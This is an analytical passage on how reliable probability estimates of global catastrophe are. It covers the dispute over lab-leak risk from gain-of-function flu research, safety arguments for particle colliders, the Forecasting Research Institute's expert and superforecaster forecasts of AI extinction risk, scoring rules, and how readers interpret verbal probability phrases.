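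In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that such research would cause a pandemic. They multiplied the chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. American laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years between 2004 and 2010, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection would then spread at 5 to 60%, so the chance of a pandemic was roughly 0.01 to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory operated. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, they expected such a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4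 billion people.

A month later, Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* used the same two steps and some of the same data. He argued that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored the precautions at his laboratory, and calculated that an infection there would spread to others far less often than once every 33 billion years. His estimate per laboratory-year is about 40 million times lower than theirs. The table shows how much each of his changes to their calculation contributes to this gap, and gives their objections from *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

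| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts his 10 workers, against an average of 34 people with access to each US laboratory | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
| Counts only viral infections, and treats none as fewer than one | 4 | He dropped the bacterial infections but kept the years worked in bacterial laboratories |
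| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Many workers behind the 0.2% rate already had vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Many of those workers also had access to treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | Someone must notice the infection before it spreads |
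| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | This contradicts the original reason for the experiments |
| All together | about 39 million | |

The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap, measured in powers of ten. Fouchier based the one for quarantine on the fact that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a worker isolated at home would meet one or none. But quarantine works only for workers who know they may be infected. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5 to 15% of escapes would go undetected. Quarantine could then reduce the risk by at most a factor of 20 if 5% go undetected, or about 7 if 15% do.

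Fouchier also wrongly took seeing no infections in *n* years to show that the rate is below 1/*n*. If the true rate is *r* a year, the chance of seeing none is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% only when *rn* reaches 3. The usual upper limit is therefore 3/*n*, three times what he used, and *n* should include only the years worked in laboratories of the relevant kind.

He pointed out that ten years of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, but that record barely helps to decide who was right. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working on modified bird flu as of 2017. Even if all of them had operated for ten years at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2% a year, there would have been a 76% chance of no infections.

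A more serious problem is that Fouchier's calculation covers only accidents inside his own laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless or uncontaminated. His vaccinated workers and sealed cabinets would not protect people who received such a sample. If such a mistake caused an infection once in a million years, and the infection had a 5% chance of spreading, the risk from these mistakes alone would be over 1,000 times the total risk he calculated.

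Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. They applied an average rate to laboratories with unusually strict precautions, and they agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for these. They also accept that the altered virus might not spread well among people, which would lower the risk. But they point out that this would also lower the benefit, because the experiments were meant to show which mutations make bird flu dangerous to humans.

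The choice of data affected the estimates even before any adjustments. Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from one US research institute's laboratories and found 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is more than 160 times the per-person rate Fouchier started from. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) put different inputs into the same model and got 3 in 100,000, far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's result than to Fouchier's.

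The US government had already paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and ordered an independent analysis of its risks and benefits. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports that the National Institutes of Health hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, to do the analysis. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in American research of this type would start a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1% a year. Fouchier's figures for his own laboratory are so much lower that it would take more than 600,000 laboratories like his to reach the bottom of that range.

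Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, then doubled Gryphon's range to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that only a quarter of the research happens in the United States. This gave a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century. Gryphon's detailed work had removed Fouchier's extreme from serious consideration, but a policymaker could still use this range to justify either tolerating the research or stopping it.

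The government did not settle on a maximum acceptable probability. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* recounts that the White House issued guidance in January 2017 and the health department followed in December with a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. The framework covers pathogens that are "likely" to spread widely and "likely" to cause serious disease, but it does not specify how likely. In January 2019 it emerged that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) report in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* that the government's biosecurity advisers were asked in February 2022 to review the rules again.

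### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Fouchier's result would be reassuring if his argument were certainly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

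The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that the risk is then one in ten thousand. The total is

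0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the report's author refined the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions which implies that journals would withdraw between 0.1 and 1% of papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones get. They also divide errors into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model too simple, as when the designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form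 of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the arithmetic.

Someone who thinks Fouchier is probably right might still give Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 a year, a 10% chance of being correct. Her own estimate should then be about 1 in 100,000 a year, over 300,000 times Fouchier's. His figure is therefore far too low for her to use, even if she hasn't resolved the whole dispute.

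The correction can also lower an estimate. If Yampolskiy's argument for a p(doom) of 99.9% had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 10%, the corrected estimate would be about 95%. A small chance of error makes little difference to middling estimates such as Ord's 10% for AI, but a large chance of error would still matter.

The formula's weakness is that it needs a value for P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what this value is. Their example sets it at one in a thousand, ten times the figure above, which makes the answer ten times higher. So the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unjustified than for replacing it with a good one.

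### The collider safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven, in New York State, in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of strange matter that would convert the nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

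Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate of exploding stars to calculate that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on what they assumed about how strangelets form.

The physicist Adrian Kent thought both groups had badly misjudged what counts as safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) pointed out that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues had even described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version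 of their paper. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but he believed the government had relied partly on the original version when it let the experiments proceed.

Dar and colleagues also claimed that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk equaled that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

Kent said that these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. If current theory is correct, the true risk is zero and so is the expected number of deaths. He proposed that people judge a limit by asking whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. This fairly tests the physicists' original claim that the limits were reassuring by themselves, but it does not measure how dangerous RHIC was.

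Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which call for continued efforts to reduce a risk until it is below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. The same standard applied to 6 billion people gives a maximum of about 1 in 10^15 a year. He conceded that critics might call this utopian, and that a full comparison should include the benefits of the research. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before an experiment took place, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

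RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from nature. If such collisions often destroyed planets, the only people left to study the question would be on planets that happened to survive. Our own survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the annual risk was below one in a trillion. This supported the physicists' conclusion, but experts had still missed a gap in an important safety argument. The argument in Dar and colleagues' paper relied on around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument fails.

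The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it would create black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to cover the case where the previous one failed. Any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced equally dangerous black holes without destroying the Earth. If it could lose its charge, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

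If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. The failures aren't fully independent, because a mistake in basic physics could affect more than one argument. Ord and colleagues praised the approach but still thought the collider needed further review. They imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. To stay within that limit, even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

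This demand is hard to satisfy, because physicists would have to estimate the danger in a world where their physics is wrong. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that does little to settle the argument, because they would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

### What a calculation can still offer

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but their paper is more convincing than a bare "one in a billion" would have been, because other physicists can check each argument separately and see how much depends on it. Ord and colleagues recommend that different people repeat important calculations, and that one team try to prove the danger while another assesses it impartially.

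A calculation can also help people choose precautions. In the invented fault tree above, mistaken samples cause five-sixths of the risk, so better checks on outgoing samples would do more good than halving staff infections. This holds even if every route is really ten times as likely as the analyst thinks, but it might not if she has misjudged only one of them. The flu dispute showed how much depends on noticing an infection early, and the 2026 study of laboratory screening models how much routine staff testing would reduce the risk that a virus escapes.

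Finally, some models that predict rare disasters also predict smaller accidents, which people can count. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate implies about one infection for every 500 years of laboratory work, so a hundred laboratories should see one roughly every five years. Fouchier's figures imply one infection every million years at his own laboratory. Regular testing and honest reporting at many similar laboratories could eventually show which rate is more accurate, but would reveal much less about how likely an infection is to cause a pandemic.

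## How reliable experts' and forecasters' estimates are

Every source on AI in Beard and colleagues' survey relied at least partly on opinion, so a minister who wants a probability of existential catastrophe from AI has to decide whose opinion to use. The obvious candidates are people who study AI and people with a good forecasting record. In the best available comparison, their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

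That comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The earlier break-even example used the tournament's median estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

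Scott Alexander describes the rules in *The Extinction Tournament*. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute paid participants for persuading others, correctly predicting lesser events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say.

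| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| From nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Ord's estimate of one in six is much higher than either total, but it also covers permanent dystopias and collapses that leave millions of people alive, which the tournament did not count.

The medians don't show how widely members of each group disagree. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions.

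The experts and superforecasters differed widely on events that have never happened, but were closer on questions with good historical data. They broadly agreed on global warming. For a natural pandemic as bad as the one in the question, the experts gave an 8% chance by 2100 and the superforecasters 4%. Alexander calculates that records of past plagues implied about a 20% chance, but he finds both estimates reasonable given modern medicine.

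### Why few people changed their minds

Estimates in the tournament mostly did not move closer together, although they ought to when people respect each other's judgement and share all their evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other.

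Part of the explanation may be that they did not argue enough about AI. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who complained that the tournament spread the discussion across 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he met only some of them. Many superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment.

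In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation for the stalemate. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and done so more freely when they did not risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only after several decades.

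The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants were asked to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

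So these people did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The institute traced much of the gap to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, such as how quickly the world usually changes. The two sides also disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

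### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
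| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Each result alone favours their view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. Because all four came from the same burst of progress, together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the combined evidence would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

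The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air that year was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Experts may expect too much of whatever technology they study, which in AI happened to bring them closer to the truth.

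Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives weight to these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found subject experts less accurate. The tournament's results do not support that preference, least of all for AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a good record on them may partly reflect a habit of expecting things to change little. That habit is usually sensible, but it would lead someone to underestimate an unprecedented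 danger.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction, and found that they did not. The correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Molly Hickman, one of Karger's co-authors on the tournament paper, had proposed judging forecasters by their record on nearer questions about AI. Her proposal remains partly untested, because the institute measured accuracy over all 38 questions and only some of them concerned AI.

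Forecasters who predicted AI progress perfectly could still misjudge the chance that AI causes human extinction. To estimate that chance, they have to judge whether people will build systems powerful enough to cause extinction, whether people will lose control of those systems, and whether everyone would then die. Benchmark scores are evidence mainly about the first of these. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, exists by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. So a superforecaster who concluded from the Olympiad result that AGI was coming soon could still put the risk at a third of the experts' figure.

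That is still enough to affect some decisions. The $330 billion programme in the earlier break-even example costs far more than its expected benefit at 0.38%, but breaks even at 1%.

The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts on AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected a machine to pass a strict Turing test in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2045. The questions differ, but the superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than the experts do. The institute also said in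 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has said so, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of the technology. But the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that at least some of its short-range questions failed as early warnings of existential risk, because experts and superforecasters answered them similarly while disagreeing strongly about extinction.

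### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it could take a hundred million scored forecasts to identify someone who overstates tiny risks. The figure comes from a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%, even if the truth is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, each would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. The number rises to about a trillion under the Brier score.

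The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance scores −0.01 if it doesn't happen and −4.6 if it does.

G's floor, *ε*, is 0.01 here. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability is below *ε*, as it is for a fraction *ε* of the questions. On those questions, F's expected lead averages *ε*/4 under the logarithmic score and *ε*²/3 under the Brier score. Over all questions, the average lead, *d*, is *ε*²/4 (0.000025) under the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 (0.00000033) under the Brier score.

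Luck affects scores far more than that. If *V* is the variance of a single score, the difference between two averages over *N* separate questions has a variance of 2*V*/*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when *d* is 1.645 times the square root of that variance, so

*N* = 1.645² × 2*V* / *d*².

*V* is 0.25 for the logarithmic score, so *N* is about 2 billion. For the Brier score, *V* is about 0.04 and *N* is about 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are about one-twentieth as large for the logarithmic score and about half as large for the Brier score, because they left out the constants and calculated only how *N* grows as the floor falls (as 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶, respectively). The larger figures strengthen their point about the situation they describe.

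But in that situation F and G answer different questions, so one of them may score better just because her questions were easier. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. The two forecasters then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where they agree, which removes most of the luck from the comparison. *N* now depends on the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, which is about *ε*²/4 under the logarithmic score and *ε*⁴/3 under the Brier score. *N* falls to 10.8/*ε*² or 8.1/*ε*². If the organisers also choose only questions with true probabilities below 1%, every question helps to distinguish the forecasters, and *N* falls by another factor of 100.

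| What F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

(The figures in this table are a recalculation and do not come from Narayanan and Kapoor. Those in the last row are approximate, because so few of the events happen.)

In the last row, G answers a thousand questions whose true probabilities are all below 1%. Her forecasts imply that ten of the events will happen, but on average only five do. The number of questions needed to detect this overestimation is inversely proportional to her floor, the lowest probability she gives. If her floor were 1 in 10,000 and every true probability were below it, detecting it would take about 100,000 questions.

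A gross exaggeration would be detectable sooner. Suppose G assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, when the true probability of each is one in a million. Her forecasts imply a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen, so if none does, there is good reason to doubt her. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

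In practice their conclusion is still mostly right. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and few were about events as improbable as these. An organiser could write several hundred more, about earthquakes or freak election results, but a forecaster who handled those well might still exaggerate the danger from AI, even with better scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that anyone who is unsure should report the upper end of her range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that she should report the mean. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the right figure is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely. A minister needs the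 mean for an expected-value calculation, even though it may look like an exaggeration.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so Karger, Tetlock and others developed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In its simplest form, two panels work separately, and each member of one panel predicts the other panel's median. If a forecaster expects the other panel to work hard and get close to the truth, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

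In a randomised experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded under the Brier score. The researchers then used it to estimate the effects of American Covid-19 policies, which can't be observed directly because nobody can see what would have happened without the policies. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, where accurate feedback arrives slowly if at all.

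The method works only if forecasters believe that more work will bring everyone nearer to the truth and have no easier way of guessing each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI. They think there is little evidence to uncover, however hard forecasters work. Since the institute has published the 2022 medians, people in a future tournament could also just repeat them. If everyone expected everyone else to say 0.38%, they could all say 0.38% and score perfectly, and the same is true of 38%. The range of estimates would narrow, and an observer might mistake this for growing knowledge.

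Hadshar, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, also cautions that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions and that nobody has shown that reciprocal scoring works on long-range ones.

The participants in the tournament who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These findings are not enough reason for a minister to trust the less worried participants more, because someone can misjudge her colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI.

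### Who answers the question

About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did. The experts who stayed were therefore unusually interested in the subject, and the tournament's report warns that they don't represent their fields.

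The experts could still be right. People who think a danger is real have good reason to study it, and they may learn things that others don't know. But nobody can tell from the 3% how much it reflects that knowledge rather than who chose to take part.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is an extreme example. It reports a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and these respondents had just heard a co-author argue for the book's thesis.

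Forecasting websites have the same difficulty. In summer 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9% on a very similar question. Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Over the following year, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Metaculus's estimate for a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15%. When the institute went back to a few tournament forecasters in May 2023, most saw no reason to change their estimates.

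Surveys of AI researchers reach more people, but only those who reply. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to respond. Suppose 30% of all researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that they are twice as likely as the others to fill in the questionnaire. They would then make up 46% of the replies. (These figures are invented.)

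The answers also depend on details of the question. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A separate group was asked how likely this was to happen because people fail to control AI. Its median was 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it. The most likely cause is that most people answer in round numbers, so a small difference between the groups can move the median from 5% to 10%. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but a minister shouldn't base a decision on the difference between 5% and 10%.

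### Averages

When people make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error. On the tournament's near-term questions, for example, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's. The median only weakly beat the formula that predicted no change, and it did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, the error in their average is typically a tenth as large as one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average is still about 71% as large as one person's, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly reduce it. The tournament's participants mostly erred in the same direction on AI progress, and no way of combining their answers could have corrected for that. For extinction, nobody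 knows the direction of the shared error.

The choice of average also matters when estimates are far apart. Suppose three advisers give 0.01%, 0.4% and 12%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.1%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because it treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors, is about 0.36%. If the first adviser had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said, so analysts often leave zeros out. A minister who trusts all three equally and wants to calculate expected losses should use the mean, which depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. A headline that reports the median hides this, as does comparing 3% with 0.38%.

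### Percentages or odds

In one experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about extinction in two ways. It first surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, members of the same sample filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, ranging from a coin toss (1 in 2) to the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million).

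| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The second method made the estimate for AI 600,000 times lower. In the earlier break-even example, a programme that removes 1% of the risk of losing every American life has an expected benefit of $660 billion if the risk is 2%. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the expected benefit is about $1.1 million, so the programme would be worth funding only if it cost less than that.

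The two answers can't both be what these people believed, and most of them probably had no settled belief about the probability. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest percentages in common use. Shown a list that includes a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the same person may put the odds at one in millions because extinction seems less likely still. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which had more effect. Researchers could find out by giving some people the examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples such as dice and shared birthdays.

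The public's estimates vary considerably even when the format stays the same. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, over seven times the institute's 2%. The most common answer, however, was about 1%.

The institute tested the effect of the format only on the public. Experts have usually thought about the subject beforehand, and superforecasters have more practice with small numbers, so the format would probably affect them less. Some superforecasters gave tiny estimates even when answering in percentages. Their highest estimate for extinction from AI was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey would change an estimate by a factor of 600, far more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. A government that commissions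 its own survey of AI researchers could put each version of the question to half of them. If the two halves gave very different answers, it would know not to rely on either.

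## Words, numbers and ranges compared

If a government decided that probabilities of existential catastrophe were too unreliable to use, its advisers would still have to tell ministers how serious the danger was. They would probably use phrases such as "unlikely" or "high", as climate scientists, intelligence agencies and AI developers already do for many risks. A doubtful number should therefore be compared with a phrase that expresses the same doubtful opinion.

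### "A fair chance"

In early 1961 the heads of the US armed forces assessed a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected people to take this as "not too good". President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The Bay of Pigs invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

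In their memorandum to the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success and a "fair chance" of ultimate success, which they said depended on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Besides lacking a number, this wording made it easy for a hurried reader to apply the favourable assessment of the landing to the whole plan. Separate percentages for the two would have made that harder.

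Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen the 30% figure, which comes from a book published 18 years later. He would at least have known what the chiefs thought, but he might have accepted those odds, especially since the chiefs added that even a disappointing result could contribute to Castro's eventual fall.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, tries to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing a table that defines its probability phrases as numerical ranges. In a study by Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, British and Australian volunteers read eight sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each phrase was meant to convey. Although they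 could consult the table as they read, only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within its ranges.

The researchers also used the answers of over 300 Americans to work out which range best fitted each phrase.

| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Range that best fitted American readers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 40–75% |
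| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% |

Although the American ranges were based on how ordinary readers understand the words, they matched only 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones. That is still a clear improvement, but part of it comes from the wider ranges for the two extreme phrases.

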